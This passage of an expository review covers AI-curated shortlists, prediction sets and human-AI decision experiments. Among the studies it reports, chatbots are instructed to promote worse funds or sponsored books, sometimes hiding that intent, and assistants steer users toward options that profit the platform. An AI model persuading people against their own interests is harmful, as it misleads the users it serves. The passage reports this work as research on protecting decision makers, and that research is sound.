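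Software can be a setter in this sense without having intentions. If a firm trains a tool to maximize the commission from each list, and lists with B and C bring in more than lists with A and B, the training will make the tool favour lists with B and C.

Both lines of work give people a reason to want less personalization. In the setter model, a proposer who knows less about the chooser has to offer her more. In Song and colleagues' model, a curator that copies the chooser's ranking also reproduces the comparisons she finds hardest. A strategic agency, however, would use what it knows about her tastes to decide which candidates to hide from her.

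### Steering by questions

An AI assistant can narrow the options without showing a list, for example by asking whether the user would like a casual dinner or fine dining. In *Controlling the Conversation*, Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026) model each question as dividing the remaining options into groups. The user knows nothing about individual options at first. With each question, she learns the average value of each group and picks the group with the highest, until one option is left.

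Suppose a diner would value four restaurants at 10, 6, 4 and 0, and the platform earns most from the one she values at 6. An assistant with this information could ask whether she wants that restaurant or one of the others. The other three are worth 4.7 on average, so she chooses it. Banchio and colleagues prove that such an assistant can lead her to any option worth at least the average of all the options, which is 5 here, and that no series of questions can lead her to one worth less. She never regrets an answer, given the groups she was offered, but she misses the restaurant she would have liked best.

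The platform does much worse if it doesn't know her tastes. Suppose it earns 100 from each of the first three restaurants and 1 from the fourth, and she values them at 0, 11, 0 and 30. If the assistant offers the second restaurant first, she accepts, because the other three average 10. If it always starts with the first restaurant, she refuses it, and then refuses the second because the remaining two average 15. She ends up at the fourth restaurant, her favourite, and the platform earns 1. If the assistant chooses at random which of the three profitable restaurants to offer first, the platform earns 34 on average. With *n* options, the best random policy guarantees the platform at least 1/(*n* − 1) of what it could earn by knowing her tastes. That is the worst case, and typical earnings could be much higher.

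Randomness therefore protects the platform here, whereas in Song and colleagues' example it protects the users. In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio compares a predictable assistant to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first, and argues that full algorithmic transparency would make assistants less effective. Users whose interests conflict with the platform's might see that as a reason for transparency.

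Much of the platform's power comes from the assumption that the diner sees only averages, since a diner who already knew the best restaurant could ask for it. But chatbots can steer people in practice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) found that people chose sponsored books 61.2% of the time with a persuasive chatbot and 22.4% of the time with ordinary search.

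Banchio and colleagues also consider a platform that can hide options, which amounts to a closed shortlist. If the user takes what she sees at face value and has no alternative to the platform, its best policy is to show only its most profitable option. If she can tell how good the hidden options are on average, and leaves whenever they look better, the platform gains nothing by hiding any. It also gains nothing if she has an alternative whose value it doesn't know, because any omission might make her leave. An open shortlist can therefore change what the curator shows, even if the user rarely searches beyond it.

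### What the choices reveal

A person's final choice from someone else's list is weak evidence of what they want most. The voter who accepts $7.9 million has shown only that she prefers it to nothing, so her ideal could be $4 million, $7 million or $20 million. A manager who hires B from a list of B and C may still prefer A, who was not on the list. If the agency's software records the hire as evidence of her taste, it may show her more applicants like B.

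The curator's preferences are hard to infer too. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) study an AI that recommends one option from each menu. It has a fixed ranking but may overlook some options on the menu or consider others that aren't on it. They assume only that if it considers an option when given one menu, it also considers that option when given any larger menu that contains the first.

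Suppose the AI recommends B when asked about applicants B and C, but A when asked about all three. It considered B on the small menu, so it must also have considered B on the large one. Since it chose A anyway, it ranks A above B. Kops and Tsakas prove that the AI's recommendations reveal its ranking only through switches of this kind and chains of them.

Suppose the AI never recommends C, and suggests B even when asked about C alone. On every menu of two or three applicants, its recommendation matches the manager's ranking. She still can't tell whether it ranks C last or first, because it may never have considered C. Kops and Tsakas conclude that an AI's recommendations can all agree with a person's preferences even if its underlying preferences do not.

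If the AI always recommends something from the menu, and the assumption linking small and large menus holds, then the AI must be reading every menu correctly and an observer can recover its full ranking. Without that assumption, recommendations from the menu are compatible with any ranking. Recovering the ranking requires a recommendation from every possible menu, and ten applicants can form 1,023 menus. An employer's records would normally contain one menu per vacancy.

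A more modest test could help show whether an agency that lists B and C is hiding A or simply ranks A last. The test is to ask the agency's software, assuming it has no randomness, to choose between A and C alone. If it picks A, its ranking cannot be the reason C made the list and A did not, so the list probably reflects a prediction about the manager. That prediction need not work against her, since a map service that deliberately dropped Alice's second-best route to spare her a mistake would produce the same pattern. Establishing whether the omission hurt the manager would require finding out whether A was her favourite or only an applicant she tends to mistake for her favourite.

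## Experiments that restrict what people may choose

The models in the last two sections assume a rule for how people pick from a list. Eleni Straitouri, Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany have tested closed shortlists on more than 4,000 people in tasks where the researchers knew the right answer or could score the result.

The researchers closed the lists because many people misjudge when to follow software that recommends a single answer and when to overrule it. Someone who must choose from a closed list doesn't need that skill. Automated systems in aircraft already restrict pilots in a similar way, by preventing them from taking certain actions.

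### How a prediction set works

A prediction set is a shortlist of possible answers to a question with one right answer, such as which of 16 kinds of object a photograph shows. Conformal prediction is a method for deciding which answers to list. It chooses a cut-off so that the set contains the right answer with a set probability, such as 90%. The method works with any classifier, meaning a program that gives each possible answer a score. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, use this version:

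1. Collect *m* cases with known answers, called calibration cases.
2. For each case, take the score between 0 and 1 that the classifier gives to the right answer, and subtract it from 1. The result is the classifier's shortfall on that case.
3. Sort the shortfalls from smallest to largest. For a target of 90%, the cut-off is the shortfall in position 0.9 × (*m* + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new case, list every answer whose score is at least 1 minus the cut-off.

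With 19 calibration photographs, the cut-off is the 18th smallest shortfall, because 0.9 × 20 = 18. If that shortfall is 0.85, the set for a new photograph includes every label with a score of at least 0.15.

| New photograph | Highest scores | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Truck 0.97, car 0.02 | Truck |
| Blurred | Bear 0.48, dog 0.27, cat 0.16, elephant 0.05 | Bear, dog, cat |
| Barely visible | Knife 0.12, oven 0.11, clock 0.10 | Empty |

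If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 19, its shortfall is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. In 18 of those places, the shortfall is within the cut-off, so the set contains the right label.

The 90% is an average, so the sets might contain the right label for 99% of clear photographs and only 70% of noisy ones. The guarantee fails if new cases differ from the calibration cases, as they might if a firm calibrated a tool on engineers and then used it to hire nurses.

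Raising the target from 90% to 99% increases the maximum accuracy people can reach when they must choose from the list, but it also makes the list longer and each choice harder.

A prediction set, unlike a list of ten names, is short when the classifier is confident and long when it is not. This variation seems to help. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a pre-registered randomized trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-length sets that had the same coverage guarantee.

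### Closed sets against sets people could override

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez recruited 2,751 people online, who gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 photographs with added noise. People were right 76.0% of the time on their own, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time. For each photograph, the researchers worked out every set of labels that any cut-off could produce and collected answers for each set. In the strict version, participants had to choose a label from the set. In the lenient version, they could also select "Other" and pick any remaining label.

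People were more accurate with the strict version across the whole range of competitive cut-offs, even though only the lenient version let them recover when the right label was missing from the set. With the lenient version, people also chose labels outside sets that contained the right one. They found the right label outside the set less often than they gave a wrong answer when the set contained it. The direct comparison of accuracy is better evidence, because comparing these two rates exaggerates the damage from overriding. Some of the wrong answers were choices within the set, which the strict version would also have allowed.

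*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* counts this system among those that achieve complementarity. In the three-applicant model, a person with 76.0% accuracy who made the final choice could not have improved on a tool with 84.8% accuracy. But that model fixes the length of the list, whereas a prediction set often contains a single label when the classifier is confident. The less accurate person then cannot replace a correct label with a wrong one, and has a choice mainly when the classifier is unsure.

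The best cut-off depends on the people who will use the sets, so the researchers had to search for it. Their 120 calibration photographs gave 120 possible cut-offs, and testing each one separately would have taken many answers. They needed fewer because they assumed what is called counterfactual monotonicity. Under this assumption, someone who picks the right label from a set would also have picked it from any smaller set that still contained it, and someone who misses it would also have missed it in any larger set. A single answer therefore provides evidence about many cut-offs.

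No experiment can check this assumption directly, because a person can see a photograph for the first time only once. But the data supported a weaker version, in which people are more accurate on average with smaller sets that contain the right label, except when the photographs are very easy. When the researchers violated the assumption by scrambling the recorded successes and failures for every photograph, the search still found a cut-off with accuracy only 3.8% below the best.

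*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) extends closed sets to groups of experts. Each expert must choose from the set, and the system then combines their answers.

### The people a closed set makes wrong

A decision support system can raise people's average accuracy while also causing new mistakes. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies counterfactual harm, which occurs when a person would have been right unaided but is wrong with the system.

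Suppose someone labels 100 photographs and gets 76 right alone. The sets leave out the right label for eight photographs, including three that she would have got right. If she still gets the other 73 right and the sets help her with ten more, her total rises to 83. That is a net gain of seven, but the sets also made her get three photographs wrong that she would have got right alone, which are cases of counterfactual harm. If these were diagnoses, three patients would have been better off if their doctor had not used the system. In the three-applicant model, the list likewise prevented more mistakes than it caused for the manager with φ = 1.

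If counterfactual monotonicity holds, a set can harm someone only by leaving out the right answer. Researchers can therefore estimate the harm before anyone uses the system by counting the cases in which people answered correctly without help but the set would have left out their answer.

Without that assumption, if smaller sets help only on average, the harm could be anywhere between 3% and 22%. The three cases in the example are the minimum. The maximum also includes the 19 photographs that she got wrong alone although the set contained the right label, because she might make up to that many errors with the sets, all on photographs she would otherwise have got right. Straitouri and colleagues often found large gaps between the minimum and maximum in their own data.

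A designer who accepts the stronger assumption can set a limit on harm. To test a cut-off, the designer counts the harmful cases it would have caused among *n* unaided answers, adds one as a safety margin, and divides by *n* + 1. The result must not exceed the limit. With 199 answers and a limit of 5%, the designer can use any cut-off that would have caused at most nine harmful cases.

The researchers tested this with five classifiers on unaided answers from 145 people in an existing dataset, leaving out the noisiest photographs because people did poorly on them. They also tested one classifier on the answers from the earlier experiment. Whenever the threshold was low enough to exclude any labels, the system caused some harm, and systems with higher coverage caused less. On the noisiest remaining photographs, the most accurate systems exceeded a harm limit of 1%. On clearer photographs, there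 was little conflict between accuracy and limiting harm.

This measure gives all mistakes equal weight, though missing a cancer is worse than missing a rash. It also averages over all patients, so a harm rate of 3% could come mostly from mistakes about one group.

### The wildfire game

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Stratis Tsirtsis and colleagues apply closed lists to a series of decisions, each of which affects the next. Participants fight a fire on a grid of 100 forest tiles. At each step, the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire may spread from the others. A tile with three trees has a 30% chance of catching fire from each burning neighbour, so it has a 51% chance if two neighbours are burning. Tiles with more trees catch fire more easily. A burning tile left alone burns out after three steps. The final score is the number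 of healthy tiles left.

An AI agent, trained on 150,000 simulated games, scores every burning tile. The system rescales these scores to run from 0 for the worst tile to 1 for the best. It then adds one small random boost to every score except the best, and lets the player choose any tile whose boosted score is within ε of the best. This ε is the adjustable setting from the first section. When it is 0, the player has little or no choice, and when it is 1, the player can choose any burning tile.

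Suppose ε is 0.10 and four tiles have scores of 1, 0.95, 0.885 and 0. The player can always choose either of the first two. The third is available only if it gets a boost of at least 0.015, which happens about 13% of the time with the boost used in the study. The fourth is practically never available.

Without the boost, a tiny change in ε could add a tile to the list and change the results abruptly. The boost makes the probability of each possible list change gradually with ε, so games played at one value of ε also provide information about nearby values. The researchers prove a limit on how fast these probabilities can change, and the limit does not depend on the number of possible actions.

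The search for the best ε relies on this smoothness. It first halves the range from 0 to 1 and tests the midpoint of each half. It then discards any interval whose average result is too far below the best, halves the remaining intervals, and tests the new midpoints with more games. With the study's settings, each midpoint gets four games in the first round, 16 in the second and 64 in the third, while the margin for discarding an interval shrinks. On the recorded games, this search came closer to the best result than one that divided the same number of games evenly among 100 values.

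The researchers collected those games by recruiting 1,600 people online, who played ten each. The 16,000 games covered the whole range of ε, most densely below 0.3. To encourage effort, the researchers doubled the pay of the top tenth of players.

Players did best with ε between about 0.08 and 0.12. On average, they did 29.65% better than people who could choose any burning tile, and 2.31% better than the AI agent. Because the measure is based on tiles lost, these percentages are roughly reductions in losses. If unaided players lost 50 tiles, the AI agent would lose about 36 and players with the system about 35. Letting the AI play the whole game would therefore have achieved about 94% of the improvement.

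A middle value probably worked best because it removes the player's worst moves without making her repeat all of the AI's mistakes. At ε = 1, she can choose tiles that the AI scores as terrible. At ε = 0, she can hardly ever depart from its first choice, even when that choice is wrong. Near 0.1, she chooses among tiles with similar scores. If the scores are accurate, a poor choice does little harm, and if they are slightly wrong, she may be able to improve on them. She also has more options when several tiles have close scores than when one stands out.

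The experiment did not test this explanation. The players and the AI had the same information about the grid, so the players must have contributed by judging some positions differently, not by using private knowledge such as a doctor gains by talking to a patient. A comparison with random picks from the same lists would have shown how much of the gain over the AI came from the players' skill.

In principle, the best ε can't do worse on average than the person or the AI alone, because the two ends of the range nearly reproduce those two cases. But a designer has to estimate the best value from noisy results, and the value that scores highest probably does so partly by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole result here, since players beat the AI at several values of ε.

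### Letting people adjust an estimate

Participants with a closed list could not refuse to use it, but employers often want staff to accept a tool willingly. One way to encourage this is to let staff change the tool's output. In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs), Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe a 2021 experiment in which doing so made people use an algorithm more but lowered accuracy.

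In one experiment, 292 students at ETH, a technical university, used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. For each profile the two estimates were almost identical, and the students knew that both sources were equally accurate, with an average error of 15 to 20 percentiles.

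When students had to accept the algorithm's estimate unchanged, they chose the algorithm 66% of the time. Letting them adjust the estimate raised that share by seven percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. Students were less likely to correct large errors than small ones, and tended to make smaller adjustments when they did.

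People can only correct errors they notice, and a short profile may not give them enough information to notice one. Sele and Chugunova expect the effect to depend on how reliable the algorithm is, how much expertise the person has, and how much of the information behind the estimate she can see. A recruiter who has interviewed an applicant might adjust a score more successfully than these students did.

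This experiment is only indirect evidence about open lists, because adjusting a number is different from looking beyond a shortlist. Like the photograph study, it shows that freedom to depart from an algorithm's output can reduce accuracy. It also suggests that employees may avoid a tool they can't overrule, a disadvantage of closed lists that the other experiments could not detect.

### From a list of answers to an action

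Someone labeling a photograph is finished once they choose an answer, but a doctor with a list of possible illnesses still has to decide what to do. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a prediction set is "underdefined". A 95% set of three illnesses doesn't show which is most likely, or how much worse it would be to miss one than another.

*Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (Wang and Dobriban, 2026) derives a rule for a cautious decision maker. For each action, she takes the worst loss that any outcome in the prediction set could cause. If an outcome outside the set could cause a greater loss, she adds the difference, multiplied by the probability that the set has missed the true outcome. She then picks the action with the lowest total.

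Suppose a 95% set lists two mild illnesses. The loss from sending the patient home is at most 2 for a listed illness, but 100 if the patient has a dangerous illness that is not on the list. The loss from ordering another test is at most 5 for a listed illness and 10 for an unlisted one. A doctor who considers only the list sends the patient home. Wang and Dobriban's rule gives a total of 2 + 0.05 × 98 = 6.9 for sending the patient home and 5 + 0.05 × 5 = 5.25 for testing, so a doctor who follows it orders the test.

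Their full method also accounts for these losses when it builds the sets. On medical diagnosis data, it made fewer critical mistakes than the alternatives they tested, especially when unlisted outcomes led to large losses. If software blocked every action unrelated to the listed illnesses, a doctor could not follow the rule.

In some decisions, the action changes the outcome. A patient's recovery depends on the treatment, whereas the label someone picks for a photograph of a truck doesn't change what it shows. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, therefore give each action its own set of likely outcomes. A separate guarantee for each set isn't enough, because the decision maker may be drawn to an action whose set leaves out the actual outcome.

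Suppose two treatments each have a set of predicted outcomes that misses the true outcome 10% of the time, independently. If every wrong set is too optimistic and the doctor always picks the treatment that looks better, she will rely on a wrong set whenever at least one is wrong, which is 19% of the time. Zheng and Jin avoid this by requiring the guarantee to hold for the action she chooses. They prove that a cautious decision maker should then choose the action with the best worst-case outcome in its set. In simulations and on data from a real email-marketing experiment, their method kept its guarantee and gave better results than existing methods.

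Hiring has the same structure, since a manager learns only how the person she hired performs. But both papers calculate what someone should do with a set, without testing whether people would follow the rule.

### Low stakes and a helpful curator

The participants in both the photograph study and the wildfire game were online workers with little to lose from a mistake, although the photograph study calls its participants experts. Professionals are expensive to recruit. The photograph study cost £7,150 without them, and Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez say that large studies with doctors would have significant costs. Straitouri and colleagues cite a study in which doctors and nurses used a Google tool that lists possible skin conditions, and improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases. However, that result doesn't show whether a closed list would have worked better than an open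 one.

Nobody outside these experiments had a stake in which labels were chosen or left out, whereas an applicant left off a shortlist loses the chance of a job. The researchers' measure of counterfactual harm counts at most one failure per decision, however many good applicants the tool omits.

The curators in these studies were also designed to serve the participants' aims. The researchers chose cut-offs that made people more accurate, and they trained the wildfire agent to save as many tiles as possible, which was also the players' goal. Closing the list helped because it prevented more mistakes than corrections. If a recruitment agency leaves out A and lists B and C to earn a higher fee, closing the list prevents the manager from choosing A. The agency could use the wildfire study's search method to find the value of ε that brings in the most fees, because the method maximizes whatever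 score it is given.

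## Experiments on order, defaults and framing

Other experiments test what happens when a curator changes the order of the options it shows, preselects one, adds another for comparison, or describes some more favourably than others.

### Order

In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) studied 284 people choosing among lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10. He first measured each person's attitude to risk by asking how much cash they would accept in place of a 50–50 chance of $10. In each round, one of two algorithms ranked 20 lotteries based on this answer and displayed the top ten. The aligned algorithm ranked lotteries by their value to the participant. The platform algorithm subtracted each lottery's average cost to the platform from that value. Participants made ten choices with each algorithm, knowing that the two differed but not how.

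Suppose a cautious participant would accept $2.50 in place of the 50–50 chance. One lottery pays $5 for certain, and another pays $10 with probability 50%, $5 with probability 30% and nothing otherwise. Under Schleef's formula, the second is worth $5.07 to her, so the aligned algorithm ranks it higher. But it costs the platform $6.50 on average, so the platform algorithm puts the certain $5 first. If she takes the $5, she gets a lottery worth seven cents less to her, and the platform saves $1.50 on average.

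The lottery in first place was the most common choice under both algorithms. Participants took it 44.6% of the time with the aligned ranking and 21.3% of the time with the platform's, compared with the 10% expected from random picking. The two rates differed, so participants were not following the order blindly. With the platform's ranking they went about two places further down the list, but they still did worse. A risk-neutral participant lost $0.57 in value per round. According to the same regression, the cautious participant in the example would lose only about $0.05, because the platform can save money on her by offering safe lotteries that she likes almost as much.

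Participants could then pay up to $1 to improve their chance of getting one algorithm for ten more rounds. On average they paid $0.14 towards the aligned one, but the amount was almost unrelated to how much they had gained from it. Schleef concludes that letting consumers choose between algorithms may not be enough to protect them.

The lotteries at the top also tended to suit the participant, so these figures combine the effects of position and quality. In the book recommendation experiment described earlier, Salvi and colleagues separated the two by randomly choosing which fifth of a catalogue of 5,495 books to promote. With ordinary search, which showed promoted books near the top of the page, participants chose a promoted book 22.4% of the time, which is not clearly different from the 20% expected by chance. When a chatbot put promoted books first in a row of suggestions and described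 them neutrally, the share was 26.8%, which is clearly above chance but not clearly above the rate for search.

Position may matter mainly because it affects what people look at. Schleef's review of earlier work describes a 2018 study by Raluca Ursu, based on an experiment in which the travel site Expedia showed some customers hotels in random order. Position affected which hotels people examined, but once she accounted for that, it did not affect which ones they booked. If hiring works the same way, the order of ten applications should matter much less to a manager who reads them all carefully than to one who stops after four. However, Expedia's customers did not know the order was random and may have taken a high position as a sign of quality. Schleef also cites an experiment by Fong, Natan and Pantle, who found that both the effort of searching and beliefs about the ranking affect how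 far people look.

### Defaults

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared an opt-out version of a choice, in which an option takes effect unless the person objects, with an opt-in version, in which it takes effect only on request. On average, uptake was 0.68 standard deviations higher in the opt-out version. In the studies with yes-or-no outcomes, the difference was about 27 percentage points. These studies compare two opposite defaults, so they don't show how much adding a default to a list that has none would change people's choices.

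Defaults had a clear positive effect in 46 of the datasets, no clear effect in ten and a negative effect in two. Chance differences between samples would explain only about 2% of the variation in results. Effects were larger in consumer choices and smaller in environmental ones.

Jachimowicz and colleagues consider three explanations:

- Accepting the default takes less effort than changing it.
- People read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it.
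- The default becomes their reference point, so that switching feels like giving something up.

Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each mechanism. Effects were larger where the default looked like a recommendation or like the status quo. Effort made no detectable difference, but few of the studies made opting out difficult. Real systems sometimes do. Chile, for example, began to require a notarized statement from people who did not want to be organ donors. If hiring software labels one applicant "recommended", it relies on implied endorsement. If it sends that applicant an offer on Friday unless the manager intervenes, it also relies on the effort of intervening and on the manager treating the offer as the status quo.

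*The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) reports four experiments in which defaults had a larger effect when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer. A manager is therefore more susceptible to a default when busy than when there is time to decide.

Researchers dispute what such averages mean. Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a broader set of studies on nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that leave people free to choose. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, they put the average effect at 0.04 standard deviations. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the same model implies a wide spread of true effects, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If those effects follow a bell curve, about 30% of nudges have a positive effect larger than 0.2, and about 21% backfire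 by more than that. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that the studies are too different for any average to be meaningful, corrected or not. The datasets on defaults also vary widely, so an employer can't assume that a particular default will move choices by 27 points.

Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, tested whether telling people about a nudge weakens it, as it should if nudges work only when people fail to notice them. Across 117 effects from 23 publications, 88% of them about defaults, disclosure didn't weaken the nudges, and on average people followed them somewhat more when they knew about them. One possible reason for the increase is that an open explanation makes a default look more like honest advice. But only two of the studies took place in the field, and the increase disappeared when Bruns and colleagues considered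 only the few studies that included a group without any nudge.

### A third option for comparison

Suppose a magazine offers an online subscription for $59 and a combined print and online subscription for $125, then adds a print-only subscription, also for $125. The print-only offer is dominated, because the combined subscription costs the same and includes more. Adding it can still affect sales by making the combined subscription look like a bargain. Marketers call such an option a decoy.

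In a true decoy effect, adding an option raises the share of people who choose an existing one. The formal models in the earlier sections rule this out. In those models, adding B to a list of A and C can only lower the chance that the manager hires A or leave it unchanged. A recruitment agency that wanted the manager to hire B could try to create a decoy effect by adding an applicant who resembles B but is slightly worse in every respect.

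The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) used the magazine example to test whether a language model protects people from decoys, in a trial with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. One group had no AI help, a second could consult a chatbot, and a third had to send it at least one message before answering. A fourth had to consult a version that asked questions to make them reflect. Half of each group saw the decoy.

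Without AI, the decoy reduced the share of people choosing the cheap subscription from about 78% to 68%. It did not increase the share choosing the combined subscription, as the classic decoy effect would, so the people who left the cheap option must have chosen the decoy itself.

For people who had to consult the chatbot, the fall was much larger, from about 85% to 55%. The fall was also larger for people who could choose whether to use it, but by less. BIT had expected the chatbot to help, and its tests suggest why it did not. With two options, the chatbot sometimes treated the expensive one as a pricing trick and steered people to the cheap one. With three, it correctly identified the decoy as a device for selling the combined subscription, but then recommended that subscription because it was better than the decoy.

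The same chatbot reduced other errors. In one scenario, participants had booked a meeting room and then learned of a better one that was free. Without AI, people were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the worse room after a large non-refundable payment than after a small one. Among those who had to consult the chatbot, the gap was 16 points. The chatbot helped when the mistake was ignoring a clearly better option, but it made people worse at comparing subscriptions.

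Uneven drop-out weakens all these results. Among people without AI, 94% finished the survey attentively, compared with 70% of those who had to use the chatbot. BIT calculated that some of the effects could shrink a lot or reverse under worst-case assumptions about who left. The results are also limited because no one actually bought a magazine.

### A chatbot that promotes one option

In most of these experiments, the better choice depends on the person's taste. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) designed a choice in which one option was better whatever the participant's attitude to risk. Investors first decided how much of a regular income of 100 units to put into an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers whose funds followed the same index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value,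 while provider B charged 6 units and 3%.

For someone who invests 50 units per period, A puts 48 into the fund and pays out 91% of the final value, equivalent to 43.68 units before growth. B puts in 44 and pays out 97%, equivalent to 42.68. Growth multiplies both figures equally, so A is better however the index moves. For someone who invests 100 units, the figures are 89.18 for A and 91.18 for B, so B is always better.

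The researchers instructed a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to promote one of the two providers, chosen at random. When they instead asked the model to find the better provider, it succeeded in 99% of 1,000 test cases. Other investors received advice from human participants who earned a commission if the investor chose a particular provider.

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
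|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral presentation | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human without financial training | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Person working as a financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised that share by 23.6 percentage points or lowered it by 29.3, depending only on its instructions. The comparison with financial advisers is less certain, because only 200 investors received advice from them.

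Investors who chose well on their own were still vulnerable to bad advice. Those who put in at least 67 units, for whom B was better, chose correctly 87.7% of the time without help, but only 48.4% of the time when the neutral chatbot promoted A. Many of them may have been following a simple rule, such as always preferring the lower percentage fee, which a fluent argument could easily persuade them to abandon. Investors who put in less had the most to gain from good advice. They chose correctly only 28.1% of the time alone, but 74.4% of the time when the neutral chatbot promoted the better fund.

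Most investors sent only one message to either kind of adviser, so longer conversations do not explain why the chatbot was more persuasive. A language model that rated the transcripts scored the chatbot's advice as more persuasive, and those scores accounted for much of the chatbot's advantage. This analysis was exploratory, and people may also have trusted the chatbot more because it was an AI.

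Salvi and colleagues found that the strongest predictors of their persuasive chatbot's success were warnings about the books it was not promoting and flat, brief descriptions of them. The chatbot almost always praised the promoted book, so the separate effect of praise was hard to measure. The researchers did not vary these tactics at random, so the link may not be causal. But it fits a familiar feature of shortlists, which is that a manager has little reason to consider a listed applicant whose summary is one dull line.

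People rarely regretted these choices. When offered $1 in place of the book they had picked, those who had used the persuasive chatbot kept the book about as often as everyone else. A user's satisfaction therefore doesn't prove that the curator served her well.

### Gains, losses and effort

Framing means describing the same outcomes in different terms, such as points gained or points lost. *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices* (Gurney, Miller and Pynadath, 2023) tested whether framing affects how much people rely on an AI helper. The 397 participants looked for the best of 576 combinations of two dial settings, and could learn a combination's value only by trying it. They did two tasks alone, then two more in which a simple AI controlled one dial. Half tried to gain points and half tried to limit their losses.

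Both groups tried fewer combinations once they had the helper. The gain group tried about six fewer over the two tasks, and its scores stayed the same. The loss group tried about 20 fewer, and its scores fell by roughly 5% of the average for people working alone. Gurney and colleagues suggest that some people in the loss group trusted the helper too much.

Everyone worked alone first, so tiredness may explain part of the decline, though it should have affected both groups. The loss group had also searched more than the gain group when working alone, so it had more room to cut back. The result is relevant to open shortlists, whose advantage depends on people continuing to search, although the helper did not produce a shortlist. A manager who thinks mainly about avoiding a bad hire might stop looking beyond the ten names sooner than one who hopes to find an outstanding one.

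### Labels and warnings

Disclosure had little effect in the two experiments on product choice. Greubel and colleagues told investors who used the bank's chatbot that another participant, who represented the bank, could earn a bonus depending on what the investors chose. As the table shows, these investors followed the advice about as often as those who used the neutral chatbot. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the difference was 0.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about eight points, so a small protective effect is possible. The investors also did not know which choice would earn the bonus.

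Salvi and colleagues gave some people more specific information, warning them that the chatbot would promote certain books and putting a "Sponsored" label on each one. Of these people, 55.5% chose a promoted book, compared with 61.2% of those who had no warning or labels. The drop was not statistically significant, but the researchers had planned the sample to detect differences of about ten points, so they could easily have missed a real effect of this size. Even if the whole drop is real, most of the chatbot's influence remained. When the researchers instead told the chatbot to hide its intentions, the share fell to 40.7%, still far above the results for position alone. People in that condition correctly identified the promoted books less than 10% of the time.

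Disclosure worked better in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on political persuasion. Some participants saw a card saying that they were talking to an AI, while others saw the same card with added information that the chatbot was meant to persuade them and a description of the practices it used. The added information made the chatbot less persuasive, with an estimated reduction on all 60 policy issues. The estimation method pulls the results for different issues towards each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 60 separate findings would be.

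The content of the disclosure may explain the difference. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed which books had a label without recognizing the chatbot's arguments as sales talk. A statement about intentions and methods is directly about the arguments. But opinions about policy differ from purchases, and no experiment here compared the two kinds of disclosure in the same task.

Greubel and colleagues propose requiring a firm to justify recommending a product if another available one offers the same benefits and pays at least as much in every case. This check does not depend on the user's vigilance. It would work for index funds, but two job applicants almost never differ only in one measurable cost.

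### Steering compared with omission

Investors in Greubel and colleagues' experiment could always see both funds, so about a third chose the better one even when the chatbot argued against it. The magazine trial also kept the cheap subscription available to everyone. These experiments measure how far a curator can steer people among visible options, but not the harm from hiding an option.

Each algorithm in Schleef's experiment omitted ten of the 20 lotteries, and the two could omit different ones, so some of the loss under the platform's ranking may come from lotteries that participants never saw. Showing the same ten lotteries in both orders would isolate the effect of order. The book chatbot also displayed only part of its catalogue, and the researchers did not test what people would have chosen from the rest. Labels would not have helped with the books it left out, because people would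 not have seen them.

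## Experiments in which the shortlist is biased

The sponsored books and promoted funds in the last section had an advantage because someone wanted to sell them, but a hiring tool can favour one group of applicants without anybody intending it. Researchers have tested whether people who use such a tool correct its bias or pass it on, and whether a shortlist balanced between groups leads to balanced choices.

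### How a list becomes biased

Developers train many tools on records of past decisions and careers, and the tools reproduce patterns in those records. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, trained two models to recognize occupations from about 259,000 online biographies. The simpler model, which weighs each word in a text separately, was 23 percentage points better at spotting female paralegals than male ones, and 16 points better at spotting male surgeons than female ones. A high proportion of the paralegals in the data were women, so any sign that a biography described a woman could improve the model's guesses.

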